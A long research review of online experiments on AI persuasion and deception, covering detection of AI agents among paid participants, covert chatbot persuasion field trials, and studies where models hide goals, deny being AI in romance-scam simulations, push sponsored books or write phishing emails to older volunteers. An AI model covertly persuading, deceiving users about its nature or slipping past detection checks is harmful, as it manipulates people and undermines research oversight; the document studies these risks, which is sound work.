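Gordon reports 100% accuracy for the check on agents, based on a pilot in which it caught all five AI systems and wrongly flagged none of about 125 people. With a sample that size, the true error rate for people could still be as high as about 2.4%. The participants also had some of the highest approval ratings on Prolific, so they may have been less likely than other members to behave oddly. The results for rival methods are useful even to researchers who doubt the 100% figure. Mouse tracking caught 94% of agents and wrongly flagged 4%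 of people, and researchers can build their own tracker. A set of visual illusions caught every agent but also flagged nearly one person in three.

Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* promises researchers "twice your money back for any AI agent our powerful study checks miss", but the detailed terms are narrower. Prolific pays double the cost of a submission, in credit for future studies, only if its own check on agents gives the submission the lowest rating. Prolific therefore pays nothing for an agent that the check fails to recognise. The guarantee also excludes people who use chatbots, submissions with a "mixed" rating, and anything a researcher identifies by other means. Prolific loses money if many agents that it can recognise get into studies, so the offer is some evidence that it expects few of them, but it is no evidence about agents that the check can't recognise.

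### Ratings and multiple-choice answers

The outcome of a persuasion experiment is usually a rating. Some commercial text detectors now do well even on short passages, but they cannot check ratings. Prolific's check for chatbot use also covers only free text, according to its *Introducing authenticity checks*. Yet about half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included AI help with fixed-format answers.

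In *Just Be Human*, Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026) offer a way to detect AI from answers to closed questions. They used 11 standard questions from research on biases in human judgment, such as which colour a roulette wheel will produce after a run of blues, and how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" appear in four pages of a novel. They collected answers from 914 Prolific participants, 12 AI models and Westwood's agent, then trained a program to distinguish human answers from AI answers.

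In tests on AI models it had not seen in training, the program scored a randomly chosen AI respondent as more machine-like than a randomly chosen person 99.3% of the time. The figure for Westwood's agent was 98.3%. Three of the questions worked about as well as all 11. The program looks for combinations of answers that are typical of people, so no answer counts as right or wrong.

This could become a good test for delegation, where an agent completes the whole study. It is much less useful for detecting AI assistance, since a participant who answers the three questions unaided and then asks a chatbot for help with the rest will pass. The questions are also public, so developers can train agents to give human-looking answers.

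Participants who paste text into their written answers may also be careless with their ratings. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4% of suspected AI users answered a comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Every chatbot they tried answered it correctly, so the suspected users had probably used AI only for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. If so, their ratings would make a treatment effect look smaller, as any inattentive participant's would.

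### What researchers do with suspect answers

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, most of whom work on language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 said they had seen AI use in their data. These 44 reported what they did about it, and could give more than one answer:

| Action | Share of the 44 |
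|---|---|
| Excluded the answers | 56.8% |
| Kept them with a label | 27.3% |
| Set them aside for separate analysis | 25.0% |
| Kept them without special treatment | 13.6% |
| Rejected the submission | 38.6% |
| Blocked the worker | 38.6% |
| Withheld payment | 15.9% |
| Took no action against the worker | 29.5% |

The respondents were volunteers, and people who had run into the problem were probably keener to answer. With only 44 of them, each percentage could easily be off by 10 points or more. (Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

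The signs these researchers relied on are more worrying. Nearly two-thirds cited a writing style that sounded like AI, and the same share cited unusually fast completion. Only 11.4% used an automated detector. Judgments of style are subjective, and people who naturally write formal, tidy prose can be mistaken for AI users. A fast answer may be careless, but it isn't good evidence of AI use. Some researchers therefore probably refused to pay people who had done nothing wrong.

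Prolific's *What to do with flagged responses?* distinguishes excluding an answer from the analysis from rejecting the submission, which researchers often treat as the same decision. Exclusion doesn't affect the participant's pay or record. Rejection takes away the pay and damages the record, and someone with too many rejections can no longer take part in studies. Prolific calls false positives "a real harm" and tells researchers not to reject anyone on suspicion alone, but it recommends rejecting submissions with its lowest rating after a brief manual review. A researcher who doesn't know how the check reached its rating may be unable to spot a mistake, and the participant would find it at least as hard to contest one.

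Small error rates add up for people who take many studies. Suppose an authenticity check wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine submissions and a member completes 100 studies that use it. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰, or 45%. In practice, the check may repeatedly flag the same people, such as those who use assistive technology or draft their answers elsewhere. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* explains that repeated flags can lead to a temporary ban from studies, which its support staff cannot lift. A member whose submission was rejected can appeal to the researcher and then through a disputes process.

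Paying everyone avoids most of this harm. Xu and Malkin paid all participants $1.25 for the short survey, including those they suspected of using AI. If about 1% of participants use AI, paying them adds about 1% to the cost of participants. Researchers who pay everyone can't deter AI use by withholding payment, but that penalty often falls on people who didn't use AI.

Excluding participants after the treatment because they are suspected of using AI carries the same statistical risk as excluding those who fail an attention check. Researchers can write the exclusion rule before seeing the data and report the effect with and without these participants to show how much the exclusion matters.

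### Rules that change the task

A safeguard can alter the behaviour that a study is meant to measure. In the summarising experiment, asking workers directly not to use AI made the summaries worse, even among those that appeared to be human-written. They kept fewer of the important terms from the original, perhaps because honest workers became afraid to reuse its wording.

Warnings about AI can cause problems in a study where participants talk to an AI or have to judge whether they are doing so. Rilla and colleagues point out that reminders can make people suspicious of the other participants. Someone who has just read two warnings and ticked a box to prove they are human may doubt a conversation partner they would otherwise have trusted.

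A voter who hears a surprising claim may well ask a chatbot whether it's true, so a persuasion experiment that bans AI use tests people under conditions that are becoming less common. In an uplift experiment, the treatment group is supposed to use AI, so a ban can apply only to the control group, whose members may secretly break it.

### Watching people answer

Video checks on panel members mostly establish who they are. Denison (2025), in *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research*, describes unannounced requests for a live video selfie, which members have an hour to provide and Prolific compares with their identity document. The check makes it harder to run many accounts under false names but, like other identity checks, does little about real members who use ChatGPT.

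Researchers have to watch participants to find out how they produce their answers. Rilla and colleagues suggest supervised video calls in which participants answer aloud. Participants can still read a chatbot's answers from a second screen, but this is harder to do unnoticed in a live conversation. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort. It intrudes on privacy and does not capture what participants do on their phones.

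Supervised in-person sessions in a laboratory give the strongest protection because staff can take away phones and control what each computer can open. One staff member can watch a whole room, whereas a video call usually needs one for each participant. Supervising Hackenburg and colleagues' 76,977 participants one at a time would have taken about 11,500 staff hours for the nine-minute conversations alone, or more than six years of full-time work.

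Supervision also changes who takes part. People have to live near the laboratory and be free at the right hour, or be willing to appear on camera. Gordon told Retraction Watch that going back to only in-person research would be "extremely regressive", because those samples tend to be less diverse. Gordon's employer sells online samples, but the objection is reasonable. People may also hide an unpopular opinion, or a change of mind, when someone is watching.

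For a large persuasion experiment, it makes more sense to supervise a small part of the sample. Researchers could recruit panel members who agree to either format, randomly assign some of them to supervised sessions, and compare the treatment effects in the two formats. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the online estimate, although it could come from an observer's presence as well as from AI use. With a few hundred supervised participants, researchers could detect a difference of 10 points, but not a half-point difference between two AI models.

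## Persuasion measured on paid volunteers and in ordinary use

Supervision and screening can establish that real people gave their own answers in a persuasion experiment, but not how those people would have reacted to the same AI if they hadn't been paid to talk to it. Nearly all the evidence on AI persuasion comes from paid conversations, and until late 2026 researchers had little idea how far it applied to ordinary use.

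### The standard design

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* used a procedure that later studies have borrowed. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific. Applicants first wrote a few sentences on one thing they would change about the world, and an AI model screened out incoherent answers. Those who passed read a consent form, which told them they might talk with an AI, and answered questions about themselves. They then received a randomly chosen political issue and rated a policy on three scales: how much they supported it, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences.

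Only the treatment group then had the persuasive conversation, in which the AI was told to hide its goal. Afterwards everyone rated the policy again, explained in writing any change in their rating, and read a debriefing. The treatment effect for the average combination of AI model and method was 9.4 points. A conversation moved people 3 to 4 points further than a 200-word message from the same model.

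The writing screener came before random assignment, so it could not unbalance the groups. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants then dropped out before the final ratings, and the rate may have differed somewhat between conditions. Attrition this low can bias the results only slightly. If 96.5% of the treatment group moved by 10 points and the missing 3.5% did not move, the average effect would still be 9.65 points. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this by assuming that everyone who dropped out had kept their original opinion, and their main results held.

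The sample includes fewer people than the usual figure of 76,977 participants suggests, because that figure counts responses. The published version reports that they came from 42,357 Prolific accounts, equal in number to about four-fifths of Prolific's active British members in July 2026. So 34,620 responses, 45% of the total, came from people who had already responded.

Repeat participation makes the results somewhat less precise, but it doesn't bias a comparison between two AI models, because the researchers randomly assigned people afresh each time. It matters more for estimates of how much the AI persuades people. The researchers explained in the debriefing that they wanted to know whether AI could persuade people on political issues, so many people in the later experiments probably knew what the AI was trying to do. The experiments understate how much the AI would move a newcomer if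 that knowledge makes people resist, and overstate it if regular participants have learned to report the change that researchers seem to want. Comparing first-time participants with returning ones would help to settle which is happening.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used a similar design to compare seven AI models. Its two Prolific experiments had 19,145 participants and covered two American issues, the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, a conversation with an AI raised support for lower fees by 20 percentage points on average, while a short campaign video raised it by 13.5. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. An instruction to argue with facts, which had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 less persuasive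 (12.7 points instead of 17.1).

The video and the chatbots both had a captive audience in this comparison. Outside an experiment, an advertisement can reach people who never asked to see it, but a chatbot can only argue at length with someone who keeps replying.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, borrows a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller. A message changes someone's mind only if that person first receives it and then accepts it. In numbers,

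average effect on everyone = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

Nearly everyone in a paid experiment receives the message, so the experiment measures only how much the message moves people who receive it. If a conversation with an AI moves people by 10 points, but only 2% of voters ever have such a conversation, the average voter moves by 0.2 points. Even this estimate assumes that the 2% react as paid participants do, and people who choose to argue about politics with a chatbot may well hold firmer views than most.

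The 2025 paper tried to estimate the cost of getting voters to engage with a chatbot. In two Prolific experiments with 10,417 participants, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. When the researchers included the cost of getting voters to engage, their simulations put AI persuasion at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. They nevertheless concluded that conventional methods were much easier to scale. AI models have become more persuasive since then, which would lower the cost per persuaded voter, but better arguments don't get more people to start talking to a chatbot.

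### A field experiment with registered voters

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both steps in the same group of people. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice input and other features of commercial products, and emailed invitations to registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it and earned money for weekly tasks such as planning a trip. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

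- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the participant's own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instructions.
- **One overt conversation (632 people).** These participants used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, they had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view of basic income.

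Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it connects to everyday subjects such as work and money. The covert chatbot could raise it at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. Participants earned $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, and they could talk about whatever they liked. (When they signed up, the researchers had told them that they might encounter persuasive information.)

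### From 4.97 million invitations to 2,566 answers

Of the 4.97 million voters who received an invitation, 7,099 started the first survey and 4,423 finished it and enrolled. Of those enrolled, 3,196 stayed active enough to qualify. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them in blocks of 20 similar people and left out the 36 who did not fit into a block. The final survey had 2,566 respondents, about one in 1,900 of those invited.

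Voter files record turnout and party registration even for people who ignore an email, so the researchers could see how the sample changed at each stage:

| Stage | People | Democrats | Republicans | Voted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the voter files | About 37 million | 39.3% | 31.3% | 72.2% |
| Email address on file | 13.1 million | 42.2% | 28.0% | 73.7% |
| Invited | 4.97 million | 43.1% | 26.3% | 72.7% |
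| Started the first survey | 7,099 | 48.9% | 18.1% | 78.3% |
| Randomly assigned | 3,160 | 51.5% | 16.4% | 83.1% |
| Answered the final survey | 2,566 | 51.1% | 16.7% | 83.9% |

Democrats outnumbered Republicans by about five to four on the voter files and by three to one in the final sample. Some of the shift came from who had an email address on file, but most came from who responded to the invitation. An invited Democrat was nearly twice as likely as an invited Republican to reach the final survey. People who finished were also more likely to have voted in the 2022 midterm election (62.5%, compared with 45.5% of those invited). In Florida, where the files also record race, Black people made up 11.0% of those invited and 6.2% of those who finished.

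Almost everyone invited from the voter file declined, so the sample wasn't representative. The file's advantage over an opt-in panel is that researchers can measure part of the resulting bias. They could weight the results by party and past turnout, but not by willingness to use an unfamiliar chatbot for three months, which no voter file records.

Almost all the losses came before random assignment, so they limit how far the results generalize but don't bias the comparison between the groups. After assignment, 81% of each group answered the final survey, and the people who dropped out looked similar across all three groups.

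### One conversation against eight weeks

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations toward the side the chatbot argued for (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069), an effect barely distinguishable from zero. A single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Expressed as support for a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert effect is about 1 percentage point and the overt effect about 21.

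Over the eight weeks, the chatbot mentioned basic income at least once to only 60% of the covert group, and in about 3.4% of their conversations. After five weeks, a third of the group had seen a mention, so Velez and colleagues added an economics news story and some suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks.

Some mentions did not argue for the intended side. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who saw at least one argument for that side by 51 percentage points. If the covert instructions had no effect on anyone else, the effect on people who saw such an argument is the average effect of assignment, 0.034, divided by 0.51. The researchers estimated it at 0.068 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.136.

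The tenfold gap is the product of two factors. A factor of about two (1 / 0.51) arises because some people did not receive the message, and the remaining factor of about five (0.36 / 0.068) arises among those who did. If the chatbot had reached everyone with the same brief arguments, the covert effect would still have been only about a fifth of the overt one.

### Different people, paid attention or a weaker message

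Prolific members may be easy to persuade, which could be why earlier experiments found large effects. This can't explain the gap between 0.36 and 0.034, because Velez and colleagues randomly assigned the same pool of voters to both conditions. But it might help to explain why their pilot on Prolific, run before they launched the service, found larger effects than the 0.36 among voters recruited by email. In the pilot, 1,000 people had one conversation about basic income or an unrelated subject. The effect was 0.56 standard deviations when DeepSeek V3.2 argued the case and 0.82 when Claude Sonnet 5 did.

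If recruitment caused this difference, people who join Prolific would be easier to move than those who answered the email, which is the kind of selection error that inflates an estimate. But nobody randomly assigned people to be Prolific members, and the two experiments differed in other ways:

- The choice of AI model alone changed the effect on Prolific from 0.56 to 0.82.
- The voters had answered a question about basic income in survey after survey, which may have fixed their opinions more firmly.
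- They had also spent three months in a study that had warned them about persuasion.
- Opinions may have been more varied in one sample than in the other, which affects any result given in standard deviations.

Chance may also play a part. The DeepSeek estimate has a standard error of about 0.10, so its difference from 0.36 is only just larger than chance would usually produce. The Claude estimate is too far from 0.36 for chance to explain the difference. It's reasonable to suspect that recruitment contributed, but the pilot can't show how much.

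| Measurement | Participants | Who chose the topic | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Claude Sonnet 5 | Prolific members | Researchers | 0.82 |
| Pilot with DeepSeek V3.2 | Prolific members | Researchers | 0.56 |
| One overt conversation | Emailed voters | Researchers | 0.36 |
| Covert, people who met an argument | Emailed voters | Participants | 0.068 |
| Covert, everyone assigned | Emailed voters | Participants | 0.034 |

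Being paid to attend to the topic explains more of the difference between the overt and covert groups. In the overt conversation, the researchers set the topic and the participant had agreed to discuss it. Participants in the covert group had come to the chatbot for something else. Someone who wants help with a household budget has little reason to dwell on a remark about government policy.

An earlier test on the same service gives a rough idea of how much this matters. During the first weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Half got a version with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the rest got a balanced one. The hidden instructions moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, so concealment doesn't prevent persuasion when people are paying attention to the topic. The comparison with basic income is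 loose, because the topic differed and the control group received a balanced argument instead of none.

The covert message was also much weaker. Sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the overt message. More exposure to these brief remarks did not seem to increase their effect. The researchers replayed participants' earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The third of participants predicted to give the most had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third predicted to give the fewest, but the effect was no larger in the first group.

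The delay before measurement may explain some of the remaining difference. The final survey measured the overt conversation's effect within minutes, but a participant might have seen the covert argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to raise an argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect on those who saw one was 0.14 rather than 0.068. Membership in this group depended on what people chose to talk about, so the estimate is only suggestive, and it is still well below 0.36.

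In practice, the effect of paying people for their attention is hard to separate from the effect of a stronger message. Velez and colleagues kept the covert arguments short because long ones would have made users suspicious, but participants noticed even the short ones. Compared with the control group, they were more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and less willing to recommend it to a friend (by 0.11). A company that told its chatbot to argue harder would probably persuade more of the people it reached, but it would also risk driving users away.

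The experiment may overstate the effect of covert persuasion, because the researchers paid people to have ten conversations a week, gave them economic topics to talk about, and picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to move. It may also understate the effect, because a company could train a model to persuade, which works better than instructions alone, or slant the sources its chatbot draws on, and could keep doing this for years. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time, but they covered only eight weeks. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later to see whether the effects lasted, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

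The result is therefore good evidence against multiplying a paid experiment's effect by the number of people who use chatbots. The paid experiments could still be right about the effect of a conversation that does take place, and an overt conversation was highly persuasive among these voters too.

### Participants who say what researchers want to hear

A participant who works out what a study is about may report a change of opinion to be helpful, which researchers call an experimenter demand effect. This would inflate the results of persuasion experiments in particular, because participants can easily guess the purpose when they rate a policy, listen to a chatbot argue for it and then rate it again.

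In the largest direct test of whether participants change their answers to suit researchers, Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people recruited through Mechanical Turk and the survey firm Qualtrics. They told a random subset what the experiment was about or what result the researchers expected, and this made no difference to the treatment effects. Some participants also got a bonus for answering as the researchers hoped, and even then the results shifted only in some of the experiments and not on average.

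The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) suggests instead that people may have failed to please the researchers because they weren't reading. If so, the finding may not extend to conversations with an AI, where participants have to read and reply. The five experiments also mostly used a short text rather than several minutes of argument for one side.

Measuring participants' opinions twice could add to the pressure to show a change or to appear consistent. *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* discusses an influential 2021 paper that found little distortion from asking the same questions before and after a treatment, but notes that this finding rests on only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced respondents. Prolific members are also experienced respondents, so the finding may apply better to them than to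 the general public.

More relevant evidence comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), which repeated the Levers design in July 2026 with 1,500 British Prolific members and 60 issues on which AI had previously been persuasive. The researchers told participants that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy. A random third also saw a label identifying it as an AI, and another third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue and the order to conceal its goal.

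| What participants saw | Average change (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

Participants who knew exactly what the chatbot was designed to persuade them of changed their views half as much as those who didn't, but they should have changed the most if participants had been trying to help the researchers. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) likewise found that a general warning before the conversation offered some protection.

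Neither result rules out demand effects entirely. A notice that reveals a chatbot's hidden instructions reads like a warning, and participants who saw it may have concluded that the researchers wanted them to resist. But they also wrote slightly more messages than the control group (3.4 against 3.0) and reported arguing back more, as we would expect if their resistance was real.

Effects that last are harder to explain as politeness. Participants who only pretended to change their minds have little reason to keep pretending weeks later, though they may remember their answers and want to be consistent. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. In the first experiment of the 2025 paper on receiving and accepting, Chen and colleagues found that 57% remained after five weeks. Much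 of the effect eventually disappears, and in the contest with expert persuaders Hackenburg and colleagues found little left after five to ten months.

Researchers can also ask participants to do something that takes more commitment than moving a slider. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, participants who wanted to sign a petition had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind it. Conversations with an AI raised the share who did all this by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Participants also gave more of their bonus money to the organisation. A few people might sign a petition to please a researcher, but probably not enough to explain effects this large.

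That paper gives researchers who want to know what people will do another reason to measure behavior directly instead of relying on opinion ratings. The AI models and strategies that changed opinions the most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero in both experiments. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The experiments had only 15 and 8 conditions, however, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

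Official records can expose answers that people give to look good. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 US election in which researchers asked participants to follow particular creators online. Twenty-eight per cent of participants said they had voted when the official record showed that they had not, though such misreporting cancels out if both groups do it equally. Seventy-three per cent guessed that the study was about effects on political attitudes, so some might have answered to confirm the hypothesis. But participants who followed creators whose content they did not see as political also moved to the left, and they seem unlikely to have been trying to confirm a hypothesis they hadn't noticed.

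Demand effects could still account for part of the gap between covert and overt persuasion in the field experiment. People who had the overt conversation were far more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they answered the same three questions just before and just after the conversation. But on the evidence so far, demand effects are unlikely to explain most of the gap, because participants' wish to please the researchers would have to outweigh the resistance that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr observed when people knew a chatbot's aim.

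## Experiments in which an AI misleads participants

People resist a chatbot whose aim they know, so researchers testing how well an AI can mislead people have to conceal its aim. They usually can't conceal that a study is going on, and participants' awareness of the study can distort the result in either direction. Some participants will be on guard for a trick, which makes the AI look less dangerous than it is. Others will assume that a university would not let anything bad happen to them, and will follow advice they might question elsewhere. Researchers can't tell from the size of the measured effect which reaction was stronger.

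The people most at risk of being deceived outside a study are also hard to recruit for one. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes two user studies of a scam detector. None of the 100 participants in one study were 65 or older, and only two of the 45 in the other were. Suppose 5% of people are isolated or easily confused, and a scam works on 20% of them and 2% of everyone else. The overall rate is then 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. A study that leaves out the vulnerable 5% would find a rate of 2%, which seems close, but would miss about a third of the victims.

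### A chatbot that sells books

Salvi and colleagues recruited e-book readers through Prolific in January and February 2026. They accepted only US residents whose first language was English and who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception. A 45-second survey then screened out 3,726 people, about 65% of those who took it, because they did not regularly read e-books. The deception requirement gave all participants some reason to expect deception, though not necessarily from the chatbot. It also excluded Prolific members who refuse such studies, and they may be warier than the rest.

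Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. "Detection" in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | People | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
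| Chatbot told to persuade | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, largely because it tailored its pitch less and described the other books more fairly. Participants still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often with the chatbot as with the search page, and only 14.6% reported noticing any bias.

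The labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the labels could have prevented as many as 12 sponsored choices per 100 people, and the result doesn't show that disclosure is useless. The first three versions ran in January and the last two in February, so this comparison is also between people who were recruited weeks apart and not randomly assigned.

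After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. In an earlier pilot that offered $2, nearly everyone took the money. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbot had truly convinced participants, since people it had only pressured would have taken the cash.

The evidence for that is weak. Books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet about two in three participants gave theirs up for a dollar, so most of them can't have cared much which book they got. The comparison is also too imprecise to detect moderate regret. The persuasive chatbot changed the choice of about 39% of participants. If those people were 10 percentage points less likely to keep their book, the overall share who kept theirs would fall by only 3.9 points, which is within the margin of error of more than 6 points.

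Salvi and colleagues then told participants which books had been sponsored and let them choose between book and cash again. Participants received what they chose this second time. The share keeping the book fell by 1.2 percentage points on the search page, which could be chance. It fell by 3.2 points with the chatbot that only put sponsored books first, and by about 5 points with each of the three persuasive versions. If 35% had kept the book at first, a 5-point fall means that about one in seven of them changed their minds.

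The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along. Perhaps the labels had not sunk in. Or perhaps the debriefing, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, encouraged people to reject whatever the chatbot had recommended. (Salvi and colleagues later found that they could not send e-books and paid out the price instead, but nobody knew this when choosing.)

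### Partners who may be human or AI

Some studies conceal whether the persuader is a human or an AI. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), Prolific members played a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to pick one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows every effect of each proposal and the target knows only some, so the persuader can win by revealing helpful facts and withholding others. The persuader was either another participant or o3, an OpenAI model, and targets did not learn which until the debriefing.

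In one experiment the targets played a role with assigned preferences, and in another they used their own. They earned $1 each time they picked the best proposal for those preferences, so being misled cost them money. When targets used their own preferences and the persuader could see those preferences, o3 won 94% of its games and human persuaders won 54%. When the persuader could not see them, o3 won 43% and humans 37%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

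These percentages come from a minority of the games:

| | Assigned preferences | Own preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Games started | 413 | 422 |
| Not finished | 47 | 52 |
| Excluded because the target's first choice did not fit the preferences | 182 | 224 |
| Analysed | 184 | 146 |

Moore and colleagues planned 200 games per condition but halved the target because so many people dropped out. In a game between two people, both players must be online at the same time, and the game ends if either loses their connection.

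The exclusions are more worrying than the dropout. When targets used their own preferences, the rule removed 75% of the finished games against o3 but 49% of those against human persuaders. The 94% figure is based on 18 games. The rule depends on what the target chose before reading any message, so the persuader can't have influenced it in a target's first game. But people played up to five games, and earlier conversations may have affected how they approached later ones. A few confused targets could also have produced much of the gap. o3's advantage in that condition remained when the researchers put the excluded games back in, so the exclusions probably didn't create it. But they did remove many people who misread the game, who may be easier to mislead than others.

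In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told participants something false rather than withholding information. They recruited volunteers from a university and its networks for a study of how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat with each of two people on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. One of the two was an AI instructed to deny being one. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platforms that romance scammers promote. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. Ten of them (46%) installed the app when the AI asked, and four (18%) when the human asked.

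With 22 people, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The partners also recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles, and some participants may have wanted the productivity app more. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers.

### Finding out who was suspicious

When Gressel and colleagues revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, and some participants said they had briefly had doubts but dismissed them. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the participants must have noticed real differences. But choosing which of two partners was an AI is much easier than suspecting without a prompt that either was.

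Researchers need to ask about suspicion before the debriefing, and the wording of the question can affect the answers. Salvi and colleagues asked participants directly whether they had noticed any bias, which may have suggested the idea to them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) asked for overall impressions of the AI and counted answers that mentioned something like an ulterior motive. This avoids the hint but misses people who were suspicious and didn't write it down. A study can ask the open question first and the direct one second.

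Warning participants in general terms that a study involves deception seems to do little to protect them from being misled. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, told undergraduates on the consent form that the study required some deception. The students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. When students never learned the right answers, a chatbot that had always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. When students saw the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the one that was always right.

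Everyone got the same consent form, so the experiment can't show how much the notice in it affected students. But students were clearly still easy to mislead. They became more careful only when they saw that this particular chatbot was wrong.

### Phishing emails to older volunteers

Researchers can recruit members of a vulnerable group through the communities and clubs they belong to. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) recruited 108 older people through a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state, with help from a Reuters journalist. The volunteers agreed to a "behavioral study on emails", and each received one to three phishing emails written by AI models, such as an offer of free coffee at a charity event. Anyone who clicked the link went straight to a page that explained the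 study.

Twelve people (11%) clicked. With a sample this small, the true rate for similar volunteers could be from about 6% to 18%. Per email, the rate was 12 in 268, or 4.5%. One of those who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

Heiding and Lermen think the rate they measured is too low, because the volunteers knew about the study and received several messages within days. That is plausible, but people who signed up for a study about emails may also open a strange one because they assume it is part of the study, which would raise the rate. Recruiting through clubs probably does lower the rate, because members of a computer club are likely to know more about email than other people their age, and the most isolated people don't belong to clubs.

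The study shows that some older people click on AI-written phishing emails. It doesn't show whether they click more often than younger people, because it had no younger participants, or whether AI made the emails more effective, because it had no emails written by human scammers for comparison. Sending ordinary scam emails to a randomly chosen half of the volunteers would have shown whether AI made a difference.

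### Manipulation in three countries

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the largest of these studies. It recruited 10,101 people through crowdwork platforms, with 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and told another to pursue the same goal without deceiving participants. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments.

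The researchers used cover stories to make the choices feel real. They said participants were testing a new investment or health platform, and they invented funds, supplements and campaign groups. Participants could then invest some of their bonus money, donate it or give it up for a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained in the debriefing that no investment or donation had taken place.

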